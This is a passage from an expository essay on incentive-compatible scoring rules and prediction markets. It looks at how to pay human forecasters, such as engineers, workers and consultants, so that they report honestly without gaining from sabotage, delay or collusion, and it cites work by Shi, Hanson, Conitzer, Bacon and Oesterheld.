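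An engineer who can only improve the project poses no problem, since alignment concerns only harmful shifts. The problem arises when the engineer can both damage and improve it. The engineer in the example could first spoil the complete product, moving to (0, 0.5, 0.5) and lowering the expected payment to 1.50. The engineer could then rescue almost all the cases in which nothing would have shipped, moving to (0, 0.98, 0.02) and raising the expected payment to 2.92. Any shift can be split into damage followed by repair in this way, so the designer has to be confident that the forecaster can't do both on the same project.

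### Where the limits could come from

Some jobs come close to the assumption. A warehouse guard who forecasts how many pallets will leave undamaged can drop a pallet but can't repair it. A quality inspector may be able to scratch a good part but lack the tools to fix a bad one.

Other jobs plainly don't fit. A courier who forecasts whether a parcel will arrive on time, late or never might choose between a slow main road and a risky shortcut. A sales manager who forecasts the size of a contract can settle for a medium one now or hold out for a large one that may never come. Choosing how much risk to take is part of both jobs, and a rule that pays for certainty tends to encourage the safe choice.

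A company can enforce the restriction by taking such choices away from the forecaster. It could require that someone with no stake in the forecast approve any change to the product's scope, or give the forecaster access to test results without permission to change the build. Approval works best for decisions that leave a trace, while ordered payments deal with hidden faults, which nobody would think to approve or reject. This division is imperfect, because an engineer can cut the scope without asking anyone by spending every afternoon on the easy features and neglecting the ambitious one.

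The designer must also consider whether the engineer can change the record of the outcome. Lauzier's entrepreneur can secretly borrow money to make profit look higher. Each borrowed unit costs 1 + i to repay, where i is the interest rate, so the entrepreneur's pay must not rise by more than 1 + i for each extra unit of reported profit. The same limit applies to an engineer who could mark an unfinished feature as finished. Under the plain quadratic rule, the engineer earns at most 2 more for a complete product than for one with features missing. The bonuses that protect against sabotage raise this to 4, doubling the greatest possible reward for faking success.

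Lauzier finds that the optimal contract prevents all manipulation when the cost of manipulation is proportional to its size, but sometimes allows it when the cost rises faster than that. The contracts that allow it give a strong reason to work hard, and if the work usually succeeds, there is seldom anything to fake. For a forecasting rule, the simpler remedy is to use a record that the engineer can't alter, such as the customer's confirmation that the product works. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* points to research on designing price benchmarks that are harder for traders to push when their contracts settle on them.

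A designer may have no reliable list of what the forecaster can do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers an employer who knows some of a worker's possible actions, suspects there are others, and judges each contract by the worst that could happen. Under very general conditions, the best contract is linear, meaning the worker gets a fixed share of the value produced. If that share is a third, the employer always keeps twice what the worker earns, so anything that guarantees the worker's pay also guarantees the employer's profit.

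A follow-up, *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, finds that linear contracts remain the best choice even if the employer picks the contract at random, and that screening, in which workers reveal what they know by choosing from a menu of contracts, can't improve the guarantee. These employers want output and have no separate use for a forecast, so the results leave open whether forecasts are worth buying. They do suggest that a designer who can't rule out any action could cautiously default to giving the forecaster a stake in the designer's own utility, the only form of payment that is aligned under every shift.

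### When the designer is unsure what to want

Now suppose the engineer can cause any shift, and the company is unsure of its preferences. A complete product is worth 1 and no product is worth 0, but the managers can't agree whether one with missing features is worth 0.5 or 0.6.

If the company can assign probabilities to these two values and wants the highest utility on average, it can average them. If they are equally likely, the product with missing features is worth 0.55, and the company has a single utility function again. The uncertainty matters when the company wants protection that doesn't depend on such an average.

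The company might demand a rule that is aligned whether it values a product with features missing at 0.5 or 0.6. The engineer might choose between a product that is certain to have features missing and a gamble with a 55% chance of a complete product and a 45% chance of none. At a value of 0.5 the company prefers the gamble, so the gamble must pay the engineer at least as much as the certain product. At 0.6 the company's preference reverses, so the certain product must pay at least as much as the gamble, and the two must therefore pay the same.

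This conflict affects the whole rule. If a rule is aligned for every shift, the payments after any report are spaced in proportion to the utilities. A utility of 0.5 for missing features puts its payment exactly halfway between the other two, while a utility of 0.6 puts it 60% of the way up. A rule can meet both requirements only if all three outcomes pay the same. The truthful payment is then constant, so the rule amounts to a flat fee, apart from possible fines for outcomes that a report called impossible. The same happens if the candidate values are 0.5 and 0.501, or with any two candidate utility functions that rank some gambles differently, unless one of them gives every outcome the same utility.

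The company could instead ask only that the engineer gain nothing from shifts that are bad at both values. Exchanging the certain product for the 55% gamble no longer counts, since the managers can't say whether that is bad. If u and v are the two candidate utility functions, the payments now take the form

S(r, ω) = a(r) × u(ω) + a′(r) × v(ω) + b(r), with a(r) ≥ 0 and a′(r) ≥ 0

The lists a × u + a′ × v, with a and a′ nonnegative, form a cone, and the slope of G at every report must lie in it. The fixed sum b(r) makes no difference because the probabilities always add up to 1. With more candidates, the formula has more terms.

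These payments are enough for alignment because a shift that is bad under both candidates lowers the expected value of each term, or leaves it unchanged if its weight is zero. The proof for ordered payments then applies. Conversely, if a list of payments lies outside the cone, Farkas' lemma implies that some shift raises the expected payment although no candidate favours it. This assumes that at least one shift is bad under every candidate. If the candidates are exact opposites, no such shift exists and the condition rules out nothing. As before, there is some extra freedom when a report assigns zero probability to an outcome.

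For the divided company, the cone requires the payment for missing features to lie between 50% and 60% of the way from the payment for nothing to the payment for a complete product. Because the payment can vary within that range from report to report, the designer can reward accurate reports of all three probabilities. One way to do this is to add bonuses to the quadratic rule of 30 for a complete product, 16 for missing features and 0 for nothing. If the engineer is certain that features will be missing, the payments are then 29, 17 and −1, which puts the payment for missing features exactly 60% of the way up. If the engineer is certain of either of the other outcomes, it is exactly 50% of the way up. Every other report keeps it within this range.

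With these bonuses, the payments span 32 units, compared with 6 under the ordered rule. The bonuses must grow as the disagreement narrows, and no finite bonuses are enough if the company settles on a single value. Knowing its preferences more exactly therefore limits how much the company can pay for the details of the forecast.

Uncertain preferences and limited actions can be handled in the same way. In both cases the designer lists the shifts that must not be profitable and permits only payments whose expected value doesn't rise under any of them. Removing shifts from the list widens the cone of permitted payments, whether they are removed because the engineer can't cause them or because the company doesn't know if they are bad. Suppose the company knows only its ranking, so that a product with missing features could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Apart from ties, the shifts that are bad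 at every one of these values are the downward shifts, so the payments in the cone are the ordered ones. The company can therefore use the same rules as one that knows its exact utilities and employs an engineer who can only do damage.

The reason still matters when something goes wrong. The engineer might drop the ambitious design, moving from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0.98, 0.02). A company that values missing features at 0.5 then loses 0.01, and if it believed such a shift was impossible, it made a factual mistake. A company that thought the value might be 0.6 has less to complain about, because at that value it gains 0.088.

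### Engineers who dislike risk

As with two outcomes, ordered payments protect the company whatever the engineer's attitude to risk, as long as the engineer never prefers less money to more. The engineer may stop reporting honestly but can't gain from a downward shift. The same holds if the employer turns the scores into letter grades, provided that a higher score never earns a lower grade.

The narrower cone for uncertain values doesn't have this robustness. An example uses the rule with bonuses of 30, 16 and 0, with 1 added to every payment so that none is negative. A project has a 65% chance of shipping complete and a 35% chance of not shipping. If the engineer makes it certain to ship with features missing, the company's expected utility falls from 0.65 to 0.5 or 0.6, depending on how much it values an incomplete product. An engineer who cares only about the expected payment would lose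 too, since it falls from 21.0 to 18. But an engineer who values money by its square root prefers the certain 18, because even with the best report the gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain 16.7.

Bonuses also give a risk-averse engineer an incentive to understate the chance of success when there are three outcomes. Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs*, use theory and an experiment to study how a financial stake in the event, among other things, biases reports under proper scoring rules. They describe the distortions as complex. An outcome bonus is such a stake. Suppose the engineer with square-root utility thinks that a complete product and no product each have a 50% chance. Under the plain quadratic rule, again with 1 added to every payment, the engineer would report those probabilities honestly. With bonuses of 4, 2 and 0, the engineer's best report gives a complete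 product only about a 37% chance.

A designer who knows the engineer's utility for money can again correct for this by paying the amount whose utility equals the score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* works this out for exponential utility, where an amount z has utility −e^(−θz) and θ measures risk aversion. A rule S is proper for such a forecaster if and only if the transformed payments e^(−θS) are the heights at the corners of planes that touch a positive concave function from above. In the usual risk-neutral case, the planes touch a convex function from below. If the designer first rescales an ordered rule's scores to be negative, the rule stays ordered after the conversion, because larger scores still become larger payments.

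If the designer doesn't know θ, much less is possible. According to the same paper, only two forms of two-outcome rule are proper for all degrees of risk aversion, setting aside reports of complete certainty. The first pays a fixed amount for each outcome, whatever the report. The second pays a fixed higher sum if the outcome the engineer called more likely occurs, and a fixed lower sum if it doesn't. The second form isn't aligned, because it pays more for failure whenever the engineer reports a chance of success below one half. An aligned rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion is therefore just a fixed bonus for success, which gives the engineer no reason to forecast carefully.

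The designer can get around this by paying in chances to win a prize. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* cites Lambert (2011), who showed that randomising over fixed sums of money can elicit exact probabilities. For the rule with bonuses of 4, 2 and 0, the designer can add 1 to the score and divide by 6 to get the chance of winning. An engineer who reports a 50% chance of a complete product and a 50% chance of no product then has a 92% chance of winning if the product ships complete, 42% if it ships with features missing and 25% if nothing ships.

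Since the engineer gets either the prize or nothing, they do best by maximising their chance of winning, which rises in step with the expected score. Honest reporting is then optimal at any degree of risk aversion, and the narrower cone is protective again. This requires the engineer to treat a 92% chance of the prize the same way however many random steps produce it. The company will also sometimes have to tell an engineer who forecast a successful launch, and helped to bring it about, that they lost the draw.

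## What alignment costs with many forecasters, and what cheaper safeguards offer

So far a single engineer has made the forecast. A company would usually rather ask everyone who knows something about the launch, without paying a hundred people separately for the same information. Hanson's market scoring rule does this on a small fixed budget, but it also gives many participants a reason to want the launch to fail. Removing that reason is expensive because the designer has to do it separately for each forecaster.

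### Paying for improvements

A market scoring rule keeps one public estimate that anyone can change. Someone who changes it from q to r later receives S(r, ω) − S(q, ω), the new estimate's score minus the old one's. As Conitzer notes in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, almost all the terms cancel in the designer's total payment. Each intermediate estimate's score is added to the payment of the person who made it and subtracted from the payment of the person who replaced it, which leaves only the last score minus the first.

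Suppose the company starts the estimate at 0.5 and uses the quadratic rule, and three employees then move it in turn:

| Employee | Change in the estimate | Payment if on time | Payment if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Second | 0.7 to 0.4 | −0.27 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.32 | −0.48 |
| Total | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.21 | −0.39 |

The company pays 0.21 in total if the product ships on time and collects 0.39 if it is late. No score exceeds 1, and the starting estimate scores 0.75 either way, so the company never pays more than 0.25, however many people take part.

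The forecaster can't affect the score of the old estimate, so subtracting it leaves the incentive to report honestly unchanged. A forecaster who believes p and reports it expects to earn (p − q)², where q is the old estimate. This is never negative. If the old estimate already matches their belief, they earn nothing.

Conitzer describes how these markets can fail to combine what people know and can reward misleading reports. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, two people each see a different one, and the market asks whether the coins match. Together they know the answer, but each alone thinks the odds are even, so the estimate stays at 0.5. If one coin is slightly biased, the first person's report can reveal what they saw, and the second can work out the answer. But the first person can instead move the estimate the wrong way, let the second push it further in that direction, and then profit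 by correcting it. Limiting everyone to one report prevents this.

### Who gains from a late launch

The second employee in the table may be honest, but will be 0.60 better off if the launch fails than if it succeeds. Under the quadratic market rule, success pays 2(r − q) more than failure, so anyone who lowers the estimate is better off if the launch fails. This includes someone who lowers it from 0.9 to 0.7 and still thinks the launch will probably succeed. Under the plain quadratic rule, the same report of 0.7 would pay more if the launch succeeded.

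Planned sabotage also pays more in a market than under the plain rule for a single forecaster. Suppose the market's estimate of success is 0.9 and an engineer agrees with it. An honest report earns nothing. The engineer can earn 0.81 by making failure certain and reporting 0, but only 0.01 by making success certain and reporting 1. Under the single-forecaster rule, sabotage at the same probability would add just 0.09. Sabotage in the market is therefore most profitable when everyone else is confident of success.

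The limit on the company's payments doesn't prevent this, because most of the money comes from colleagues. When the product is late, those who raised the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 lose 0.56 between them, and the company pays the other 0.25.

Putting the outcome bonus into the scoring rule doesn't help either, because it appears in both the new score and the old one and cancels. The designer has to pay each forecaster a separate bonus of at least 2q to protect against every possible report. With a bonus of 2q, an honest forecaster expects (p − q)² + 2qp, which equals p² + q². The designer can charge an entry fee of q² without making any honest forecaster expect a loss, which leaves p². The forecaster would expect the same amount without a market, under the quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 and a fee of 1. Aligning the market this way therefore loses all the savings from paying only for improvements.

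### How much a rule rewards thought

A designer could avoid the cost by paying everybody almost nothing, so a fair comparison needs a measure of how strongly a mechanism rewards forecasting. Shi and colleagues define one in an erratum to their 2009 paper. A rule provides incentive c if, for every fixed report a forecaster might make without thinking, there is some belief at which honest reporting would earn at least c more than that report. When several forecasters each report once, this must hold for each of them, whatever the others report.

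Under the quadratic rule, reporting r when the true belief is p lowers the forecaster's expected score by (r − p)². The safest report to make without thinking is 0.5, which loses at most 0.25, when thinking would have made the forecaster certain. Any other fixed report can lose more, so the quadratic rule provides an incentive of 0.25. The market version provides the same incentive, because the score it subtracts doesn't depend on the forecaster's own report.

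The measure depends only on the belief at which thinking earns a forecaster the most, and that belief may be unlikely. Once ninety-nine colleagues have pushed the estimate to 1, the hundredth gains 0.25 or more from an honest report only if they think the chance of success is 50% or less. If they have no reason to expect to find that the chance is so low, they may as well copy the estimate. A company comparing two mechanisms with the same incentive c should therefore also ask how often each would reward employees for investigating.

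### Why an aligned mechanism pays everyone

Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, an aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as an unaligned one. They report a similar result for restricted actions and for designers who are unsure of their own utilities.

With two outcomes, the lower bound takes only a few steps to prove. Suppose honest participants never expect a loss, so each one's expected payment G(p) is at least 0 at every belief p. Suppose also that one forecaster always reports a probability just above 0 without thinking. An aligned rule pays that report at least as much for success as for failure. The payment for failure is very close to G(0), which is at least 0, so this forecaster receives about 0 or more whatever happens.

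If the rule provides incentive c, then at some belief an honest report must earn at least c more than the thoughtless one. At that belief, G is at least c. Because G never falls as success becomes more likely, G(1) is also at least c. So a forecaster who is certain of success, and right, must receive at least c. The argument uses a report just above 0 because a report of exactly 0 could carry a fine for success.

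This applies to each forecaster, whatever the others report. If all n forecasters are certain of success and the product ships on time, the designer owes at least nc. With c = 0.25 and 100 forecasters, that is at least 25. The quadratic market provides the same incentive and never pays more than 0.25 in total.

The designer can meet this bound by offering every forecaster a bet of 0.25 on success at even odds. Forecasters who think success is more likely than failure take the bet, and the rest decline and receive nothing. Someone who decides without thinking may lose 0.25 by betting when failure is certain, or miss out on 0.25 by declining when success is certain, so the incentive is 0.25. No forecaster gains from failure. From the bets alone, the designer learns only whether each forecaster thinks success is more likely than failure, but adding one hundredth of the aligned quadratic rule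 lets the designer learn the exact probability. With that addition, 100 forecasters could receive at most 26 in total.

The designer pays this much only when the launch goes well. If everyone is certain of failure, the designer pays nothing, and if all 100 put the chance of success at 0.7, the bets cost 10 on average. A company that already pays staff a bonus for a successful launch might find 25 acceptable. A research group that only wants an accurate estimate probably would not, especially since many forecasters may have the same information. Conitzer objects that when many forecasters report the same facts, any mechanism that rewards them individually pays each in full, although only the first contributed anything new.

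### Ways around the bound

Paying only one of the 100 forecasters, chosen at random, doesn't save money if the designer wants to keep the same incentive. Each forecaster has a 1% chance of payment, so the incentive falls from 0.25 to 0.0025 unless the designer multiplies the payment by 100. One person then receives 25 instead of 100 people receiving 0.25 each. The bound still holds because the same argument applies to each forecaster's expected payment. The lottery also exposes the chosen person to a loss of 25 if they bet on a launch that fails. Announcing the choice in advance would save money, but the other 99 would have no reason to think about their forecasts.

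An entry fee works better if forecasters agree to it before they know anything about the project. Suppose half of all projects succeed, and the forecasters will learn for certain whether theirs will. The even-odds bet is then worth 0.125 to each of them on average, and the company can charge that amount in advance, perhaps through a lower salary. With 100 forecasters, the company pays a total of 12.5 after a success and collects 12.5 after a failure, so on average it pays nothing. However, anyone who discovers that the project will fail expects a loss and would like to withdraw. The fee also can't remove the difference in a forecaster's pay between success and failure, which must still be at least c for someone who forecasts the outcome correctly in both cases.

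The company can save much more by identifying who can affect the launch. If only five of the 100 forecasters could delay it, the company can offer those five the bets and put the other 95 into the quadratic market. The most it can then pay is 1.5. This arrangement fails if someone in the market bribes one of the five, or if the company misjudges who could delay the launch. For a software launch, it might overlook a cleaner with access to the server room.

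In some markets, no designer pays for forecasts. According to Columbia Economics Review's *Use with Caution*, the betting site Kalshi matches buyers with sellers through an order book. Apart from fees, one trader's winnings come from another's losses. Such a market can't be aligned for everyone who trades in it, because when one trader gains from success, someone on the other side must gain equally from failure.

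### When the work itself matters to the employee

A company that can't afford the bonuses may still be safe if its employees have enough other reasons to do their jobs. Di and colleagues calculate how strong those reasons must be in a model with two employees, Alice and Bob. Each week, both decide whether to work hard and then report a probability in a quadratic market. The project's chance of success is the share of weeks in which they worked hard, weighted by each person's influence. With two weeks and equal influence, one week of hard work by one person adds 25 percentage points to that chance.

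When hard work is rewarding and the two have equal influence, the result requires each week's work to be worth more than 1/8, a small amount in a market where the best and worst scores differ by 2. If the estimate is at 1 and Alice slacks for one week, the true chance falls to 0.75, and she expects to earn 2 × 0.25², or 1/8, by reporting the lower chance. She keeps working if the week's work is worth more to her than that.

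But this threshold is too low for someone who plans both weeks together. In the second week, the model includes only the profit from that week's report, although the payment for Alice's first report still depends on what she does then. Suppose the estimate starts at 1 and Alice plans to slack in both weeks while Bob works. The chance of success is then 0.5, and she expects to earn 0.5 by reporting this in the first week. If she works honestly instead, she gives up that profit for two weeks' reward, which may total only slightly more than 0.25. To deter this plan, each week's work has to be worth at least 0.25, twice the stated threshold.

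The general idea still holds after this correction, because a large enough reward for working outweighs the market's incentives. But when hard work is unpleasant enough, both employees slack, as they would without the market, so the project is certain to fail and they honestly report 0. The proof for that case also requires the employee who moves first to have less than a third of the influence.

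In an example where effort brings neither burden nor reward and the initial estimate is 75%, Alice slacks in both weeks and Bob works in both. The project then has a 50% chance of success, but the final estimate is about 81%. Di and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies how employees learn from each other's reports, and that their simulations with more than four weeks were inconclusive. They hope the model will prompt experiments, which seem necessary before a company relies on a particular threshold.

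### Smaller trades and penalties

The designer can also reduce what a saboteur stands to gain. Huang and Shoham's *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* proposes trade limits, which cap how far the price can move at a time. The limits are meant for a different kind of manipulator, one who wants the market to show a high probability and doesn't care about making or losing money in it. But they also reduce the profit from sabotage. If each person can move the estimate by only 0.1, an engineer who makes failure certain when the estimated chance of success is 0.9 earns 0.17 instead of 0.81.

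But an honest tester who discovers a fatal fault faces the same limit and also earns 0.17 instead of 0.81. Both correctly report that the launch will fail, so a payment based on the report and the outcome can't distinguish someone who found the problem from someone who caused it. Di and colleagues likewise warn that limits on trading may stop people from revealing what they believe. If the limit applies to each trade rather than each person, nine trades in a row will take the estimate from 0.9 to 0 unless somebody intervenes.

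A cap on the money at stake has a similar effect. Lecture notes for the course *CS269I: Incentives in Computer Science* report that the Iowa Electronic Markets, a non-profit research project where people bet on elections, limited each trader to $500. That limit makes it hardly worthwhile to interfere with a national election. The cap would be less reassuring for an outcome that one person can easily change. A trader can also still make a large profit on an event that everyone else thinks unlikely. For example, $500 spent on contracts that cost 10 cents and pay $1 can earn a profit of $4,500. Some decision mechanisms go further and ban bets against success.

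Penalties avoid the problem that limits create for honest testers, because they depend on evidence of what someone did. If sabotage would earn an engineer $810 and has a 10% chance of discovery, the penalty must be at least $8,100 for the expected loss to offset the gain. Losing a job would usually cost the engineer more than that. The company needs records of who traded and who changed the product, and even then it may struggle to prove that an engineer worked slowly on purpose.

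### Two traders who decide the outcome

Di and colleagues' protection relies on effort being a burden or a reward in itself. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, study what happens when the actions are no burden and both traders can affect the outcome. Alice and Bob each receive private information. Alice moves the market estimate first, and Bob may trade after her. Both then choose 0 or 1, and the average of their choices is the outcome. In a product launch, the choice could be whether to finish one's half of the work. If Bob hasn't traded, he chooses honestly according to his information.

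If Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice end up deciding the outcome themselves. Suppose the market is quadratic and starts at 0.5. If Alice thinks Bob's information is probably good, she moves the estimate to 0.75 and chooses 1. Bob then moves it to 1 and also chooses 1. Together they earn the maximum of 0.25, and Alice gets three quarters of it. If she thinks Bob's information is probably bad, she moves the estimate to 0.25 instead, and both choose 0 even if each could have finished their half.

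Alice stops at 0.75 because she needs Bob's cooperation. At that point, Bob earns 0.0625 by going along with her. He would earn the same by choosing 0, which makes the outcome 0.5, and reporting 0.5. If Alice took any more of the profit, Bob would earn more by choosing 0. They don't need to talk, since Bob can work out what to do from her report.

The market then looks perfectly accurate because its final estimate matches the outcome, but neither trader's choice has to reflect what they knew about the project. Prices become informative only when Bob is very likely to stay out of the market and choose honestly. With the quadratic rule, if Alice sees a 25% chance that Bob's information is bad, the probability that he doesn't trade must be at least about 95%. In one example with the logarithmic rule, where Alice is almost completely unsure about Bob's information, the threshold is 83%.

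These results suggest keeping most of the people who can affect an outcome out of the market on it, but those people often have the best information. In *Instructor Rating Markets*, Chakraborty, Das and three co-authors describe a real market with this problem that they ran at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in the autumn of 2010. More than 200 students traded on the ratings of the instructors of ten classes. The students in a class also supplied its ratings, so they could in principle bet on a bad rating and then give one.

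In the 2013 abstract, Chakraborty and colleagues report little evidence that raters attempted manipulation. Prices were significantly more informative than past ratings. Most of the useful information about a class came from the students in it, so excluding them for fear of manipulation would have made the market much less informative.

The result is encouraging for low-stakes markets, but it doesn't refute the model. The students traded with play money, each rating was only one of several, and a student might care more about giving an instructor fair feedback than about a trading score. In the model, two people control the whole outcome and care only about profit. An engineer who could earn a month's salary by delaying a launch is somewhere between the students and the people in the model.

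### How often people sabotage for profit

Stock markets have long offered much larger rewards for sabotage, since anyone can bet against a company's shares and then burn down its factory or poison its products. Hanson argues in *Market Sabotage is Rare* that this almost never happens. In one of his examples, from 2002, a systems administrator planted a destructive program in the computers of the brokerage PaineWebber after buying options that would gain from a fall in the share price. The administrator lost money and was caught. In another, from 2010, someone who had bet against a European firm poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the poisoner was caught.

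The closest thing to successful sabotage that Hanson finds is criminals selling a firm's shares and then attacking it with ransomware or stealing its data. He also mentions people who buy insurance and then burn buildings or hurt others. He concludes that successful sabotage seems limited to people who trade with their own money, can do the damage themselves, and feel fairly safe from detection. Prediction markets usually involve less money than stock markets, so he expects even less sabotage in them, unless the event is much easier to influence than a firm's share price. For anyone still worried, he first recommends making sure investigators can subpoena trading records.

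Known cases are a poor guide to how often sabotage succeeds, because saboteurs try to make the damage look like an accident. This matters less for factory fires, which get investigated, than for missed software deadlines, which are so common that nobody would look for a culprit. Hanson's exception for events that are easy to influence also covers most of the cases aligned rules are meant for. An engineer who can't noticeably move a company's share price may still be able to delay one of its products by a month.

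A reader commenting on Hanson's post objects that sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi attract different people than the stock market does, and asks for a history of horse poisonings instead. The reader gives no evidence for the claim about who uses these sites, but horse racing is a good comparison because a racehorse is much easier to disable than a corporation, and people can bet on the result within hours.

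The traders in the 2026 study of settlement manipulation could change the outcome even more easily, by buying or selling an asset, without breaking anything or physically hurting anyone. That is much closer to cutting corners on a project than to poisoning an executive. A company that relies on sabotage being rare should therefore look at how easily its own forecasters could change the result and how likely they would be to get caught, rather than at the stock market's overall record.

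## Forecasters who also do the work or recommend the decision

A company can't stop programmers from influencing the completion date they predict, or consultants from influencing the decision they advise on, because it pays them to have that influence. The payment rule has to reward accurate forecasts without giving programmers a reason to work slowly or consultants a reason to recommend a worse plan.

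### Predicting your own finishing time

In 2009 IBM began using a form called a Blue Sheet, which records how much effort a project manager expects a software task to take and when the worker finishes it. IBM used these records to score both the manager and the worker, and it recognized the top scorers. Bacon and colleagues, two of whom worked at IBM, found some evidence that workers and managers were colluding, although employees had supplied much of the data themselves.

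In their model of such a system, the worker tells the manager what they know about a task, and the manager predicts a completion time x̂. The worker then completes the task at time x, and both receive scores that depend on x̂ and x. The worker can't finish sooner than their best effort allows, but can slow down or pretend that a finished task is unfinished. They can do this only up to a latest time, beyond which the delay would be obvious.

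Suppose a task takes 4 or 8 days with equal chance if the worker does their best, and never more than 10. A natural score is the negative squared error, −(x̂ − x)², where x̂ is the predicted number of days and x is the actual number. The honest prediction is 6 days, which is off by 2 either way, so honest work scores −4. A worwho predicts 8 days and always stalls until day 8 scores 0, the best possible score. Even after an honest prediction of 6, a worker who could finish on day 4 scores higher by waiting until day 6.

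Bacon and colleagues want a scoring system under which the worker shares information honestly and always makes their best effort, whatever the manager predicts. The manager should predict the average completion time under that effort, and the two shouldn't be able to raise their combined score by colluding.

Some of these properties are easy to get without the others. For example, the company could score the manager by −(x̂ − x)² and the worker by 2x̂ − x. The worker then loses a point for every extra day, so works as fast as possible, and the manager does best by predicting the average. But a worker who knows that the task will take 4 days won't want to tell a manager who expects 6, because the lower prediction would reduce the worker's score by 4 points. The two can also gain by colluding. Honest work earns them a combined 2 points on average, 6 for the worker and −4 for the manager, but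 they get a combined 10 points if the manager predicts 10 days and the worker finishes on day 10.

The paper's main theorem is that all four properties hold together exactly when the scores meet two conditions. Both scores must be proper for the mean, meaning that no prediction has a higher expected score than the true average completion time. Neither the worker's score nor the sum of the two scores may rise as the task takes longer, whatever the prediction.

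Savage's tangent construction also works for averages. Every smooth score that is proper for the mean has the form

f(x) + G(x̂) + (x − x̂) × G′(x̂)

where G is convex and f(x) depends only on the completion time. With G(x̂) = x̂², the part after f(x) is 2xx̂ − x̂². For a given prediction, this part rises by 2x̂ for each extra day, which is at most 20 because no prediction exceeds 10. A charge of 20 a day therefore removes any gain from delay, and the score becomes

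−20x + 2xx̂ − x̂²

A worker who works honestly now scores −120 + 72 − 36 = −84 on average, while one who stalls to day 8 and predicts 8 scores −160 + 128 − 64 = −96. Each extra day lowers the worker's score by 8 points after a prediction of 6, by 2 points after a prediction of 9, and not at all after a prediction of 10. If the worker and the manager both receive this score, the system has all four properties.

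### Dividing a task into predictions

Negative scores can distort the pace of work when tasks keep coming. Bacon and colleagues describe a worker who would rather spend 10 hours on a task and score −2 than spend 1 hour and score −1, because finishing early means spending the next nine hours collecting more negative scores. In the 10-day example, adding 200 to every score keeps scores from falling below zero.

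That creates a different problem if workers can choose how many predictions to make. Suppose the task has two halves, each independently taking 2 or 4 days with equal chance. A worker who makes a single prediction for the whole task earns 116 on average. Predicting the halves separately earns an average of 149 for each, or 298 in total, even though the time spent on the first half gives no information about the second. Bacon and colleagues prove that under a quadratic rule of this type whose scores are never negative, the worker will always split independent subtasks.

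They suggest paying the bonus only when the whole task is complete, which requires the company to tell a finished task from a finished subtask. Splitting then earns 98 points and a single prediction earns 116, so the worker won't split. But a company might want separate predictions when the first half gives useful information about the second, and it can encourage them by also paying a small amount for each prediction. Suppose the second half takes exactly as long as the first with probability r, and otherwise its duration is independent of the first's. If the company pays 17.5 points per prediction, the worker splits the task only if r is at least about 0.71.

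Allowing the pair to update a prediction as the work proceeds is harder. If the company averages the scores of all their predictions, they can submit many just before the task is finished, when they are almost certain of the answer. If it accepts predictions only at fixed intervals, the worker may slow down to fit in another prediction. Averaging the score over time rewards working slowly on the parts that are easiest to predict. Bacon and colleagues leave this problem open.

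### Why delay is easier to deal with than other influence

Bacon and colleagues say they could have derived their theorem from the work of Shi and colleagues by extending that work from probabilities of separate outcomes to the average of a continuous quantity, then choosing a particular utility function for the company. They considered this unnecessarily complicated and proved the theorem directly.

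The worker in this model can only cause delay, which is a downward shift if the company prefers earlier completion. Requiring that a longer time never pay more is then the same as requiring ordered payments. The company only has to decide that sooner is better, not how much a day is worth to it.

The company can also ask for more than the average while keeping the score aligned. As in the three-outcome case, it could ask a series of yes-or-no questions, here whether the task will be finished by each day, and add a bonus whenever the answer turns out to be yes. Under the score for the average, honest work earns −84 whether a task will certainly take 6 days or is equally likely to take 4 or 8. The yes-or-no questions would reward the worker for knowing which is the case, which would probably be useful to whoever schedules the next project.

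Two of the theorem's assumptions can fail in a real office. The first is that the worker is indifferent between working and slacking, or already has some other reason to work, such as the chance of promotion. A worker who has predicted 9 days and dislikes the job may give up 2 points for a day of rest. The second is that workers can't claim to have completed a task when they haven't. A worker who has predicted 6 days earns 8 points by handing in shoddy work a day early. The Blue Sheets included an assessment of quality, but the workers made it themselves, and the model leaves it out.

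### Why an adviser might recommend a predictable failure

Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who influences a project by giving advice rather than doing the work. A company asks the expert to recommend a plan and predict what will happen if the company follows it. The company always follows the recommendation, so it later sees how that plan turned out but never learns what the rejected plans would have achieved. A decision scoring rule pays the expert based on the prediction and the result. It is proper if the expert does best by recommending the plan with the highest expected utility for the company and predicting its outcome honestly.

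The plain quadratic rule fails this test. Suppose one plan is equally likely to earn the company any whole number of millions from 0 to 9, and another is certain to earn nothing. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.1 for the first plan and 1 for the second. A consultant paid by this rule will therefore recommend the plan that earns nothing. The forecast will be perfectly accurate, and the company may never discover that it gave up an expected profit of 4.5 million.

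The company doesn't know in advance which plans the expert can choose from or what the expert believes about them. Any two lists of probabilities could describe two available plans, so a proper rule must never pay more for an honest forecast of the worse one. Alignment imposes the same condition on a forecaster who can cause any shift, although the expert here may have no power over the outcome once the company has chosen. As before, honest forecasts of plans with equal expected utility must pay the same, except at the highest or lowest possible utility.

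The payment is therefore a fixed sum plus a nonnegative stake in the company's utility, and the report sets both. Alignment requires this same form when any shift is possible. An expert paid this way loses nothing by misstating a plan's probabilities if the report still gets the plan's expected utility right.

A proper decision scoring rule can strictly reward an expert for recommending the best plan and stating its expected utility, but not for revealing how likely each outcome is. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe this as an extension of an earlier impossibility result by Othman and Sandholm. A company can still pay for accurate forecasts of anything the recommendation doesn't affect. If it has a confidential customer survey, for example, an expert can predict the survey's result under the ordinary quadratic rule and give a separate recommendation for each possible result.

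### Buying shares in the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the expert's stake as shares in the project, which the company gives or sells to the expert. Each share pays the company's realised utility, y, and the report determines how many shares the expert holds and what they cost.

In the simplest example, the expert reports an expected utility of m and receives

my − m²/2

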